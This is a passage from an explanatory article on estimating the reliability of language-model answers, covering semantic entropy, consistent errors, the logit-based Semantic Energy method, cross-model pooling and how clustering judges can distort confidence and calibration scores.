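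If two questions produce the same pattern of agreement, any score computed from that pattern is the same for both, even if one answer is right and the other wrong. A better judge or aggregation rule cannot solve this. Telling the two cases apart requires information beyond the pattern of agreement.

Two position papers build on this. *Position* argues that current methods measure a model's internal consistency instead of its correctness, so they miss "confident hallucinations" and may give users a false sense of safety. Hoche and several co-authors argued in May 2026 that semantic uncertainty measures disagreement, not reliability, as their title puts it. Hoche and colleagues later cited that paper, in work on equivalence judges, as a warning against confusing the two.

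Disagreement can also mislead when a question has several correct answers. For "Name a planet with rings", the entropy can be high even though every answer is right.

The position papers are right that the scores measure agreement, not accuracy. The scores may still indicate reliability, because agreement and accuracy can be correlated, and the results for base models show that they sometimes match closely. If consistent errors are common, a calibration test will show it, because unanimous answers will be right much less than 100% of the time.

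In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) report how often two post-trained models, Qwen3 8B and Baidu's ERNIE 21B, were right when all of their answers to a question fell into one cluster. Qwen was right 55.8% of the time on Chinese factual questions and 75.1% on TriviaQA. For ERNIE, the figures were 77.0% and 85.9%. A user who took unanimity as certainty would therefore have been wrong on 14% to 44% of these questions, depending on the model and question set.

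The problem may grow as models improve. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* suggests that strong models tend to repeat the same mistake when they don't know an answer, because they make educated guesses where weak models guess more or less at random. The evidence is indirect. Pooling answers from several models beat the best single model in the pool more reliably when the models were strong, as one would expect if each strong model repeats its own mistakes but different models make different ones.

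### Semantic Energy

Ma and colleagues look for the missing information in the model's logits, the raw scores that it gives to possible next tokens before software converts them into probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between the scores. With two possible tokens, logits of 12 and 8 give the first a probability of 98.2%, and so do logits of 4 and 0. Ma and colleagues argue that the overall level of the scores, which the conversion discards, matters because earlier work found higher logits on inputs that resemble a model's training data.

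Their method, Semantic Energy, samples and clusters the answers as usual. By analogy with physics, where low-energy states are stable, it defines the energy of a token as the negative of its logit. It averages the energies over the tokens of each answer, adds up the averages in a cluster, and divides by the total number of samples n:

U(C) = (1/n) Σ E(a), over every answer a in cluster C.

The score equals the cluster's share multiplied by the average energy of its answers, where energy is the negative logit. A cluster with a share of 0.7 and an average logit of 20 scores −14, while a unanimous cluster with an average logit of 12 scores −12. Lower scores mean higher reliability, so the first cluster counts as more reliable despite having less agreement.

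The next table gives AUROCs for all questions and for those with a single cluster:

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy, all | Semantic Energy, all | Semantic Energy, one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Chinese factual | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE 21B, Chinese factual | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE 21B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

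When all the sampled answers to a question fall into one cluster, semantic entropy is always 0, so its AUROC on these questions is exactly 0.5. Semantic Energy improves on this by 13 points on average. This confirms that the logits contain some information about consistent errors, but with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, most of these errors are still hard to spot.

Ma and colleagues used semantic entropy as their only baseline, so it is also unclear how much the raw logits add beyond ordinary token probabilities, the most obvious alternative. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* points out that token probabilities could in principle reveal a consistent error, since a model can repeat an answer while giving its tokens low probability.

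They also concede that logits are not strictly energies. Training adjusts the differences between logits but does not directly give their overall level any meaning. Any useful pattern in that level is a side effect of the weights' starting values and the limits training places on them, so it could differ from one model to the next. The method also needs access to logits, which many commercial providers do not offer.

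Answers from other models can add information. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* compared 586 teams of strong, similarly capable models with their own members, using about 40 answers per question in total for each team or single model. Pooling raised accuracy by 1.3% and AUROC by 1.8% on average over the best single member, which a user would not usually know in advance. The gains over the median member were 3.7% and 5.6%.

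*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh et al., 2026) separately measures how much a model's own answers vary and how much they differ from other models' answers, then adds the two measures. In tests of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten long-form tasks, disagreement with other models reliably flagged failures where the model's own answers varied little.

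### When one clustering picks the answer and scores it

Many programs use the same clusters to choose a reply and to report how far to trust it, so an error by the judge affects both. In the earlier example, four answers are correct and two different wrong answers occur three times each. If the judge merges the wrong answers, the program returns one of them. The winning share also rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and the entropy falls from 1.09 to 0.67, so the program reports more confidence in the wrong reply than it would have reported in the correct one.

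False splits are less dangerous in this respect. If six answers are correct and four share a mistake, splitting the correct ones into two groups of three leaves the mistake as the largest cluster. But its share is only 0.4 and the entropy is 1.09, so a program that withholds uncertain answers would probably withhold this one.

A calibration test may fail to expose false merges if the judge that clusters the answers also grades them. Suppose a model's answers are split between KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D. A judge that does not distinguish the two variants will put all the answers in one cluster and accept either variant as correct, so the test records full confidence and full accuracy. In the extreme case, a judge that treats all answers as equivalent makes every model perfectly calibrated. The definition that Nakkiran and colleagues use permits this because it applies the same grouping to the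 model's answers and to the reference. Good calibration is therefore informative only if the grouping separates answers whose differences matter to users.

Farquhar and colleagues partly separated the two roles by grading a separate low-temperature reply, so a false merge could lower the entropy without changing the reply. However, the entropy is calculated without that reply, so it is still low if nine samples agree and the reply contradicts them. Reporting the share of samples that match the reply would avoid this.

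A second, stricter judge can provide that share. After the program has chosen a reply, the judge compares it with each other sample and counts only clear matches. In the example with two merged mistakes, the wrong reply's share would be three samples out of ten instead of six. This takes nine extra comparisons for ten samples, and it helps only if the second judge does not confuse the same answers as the first.
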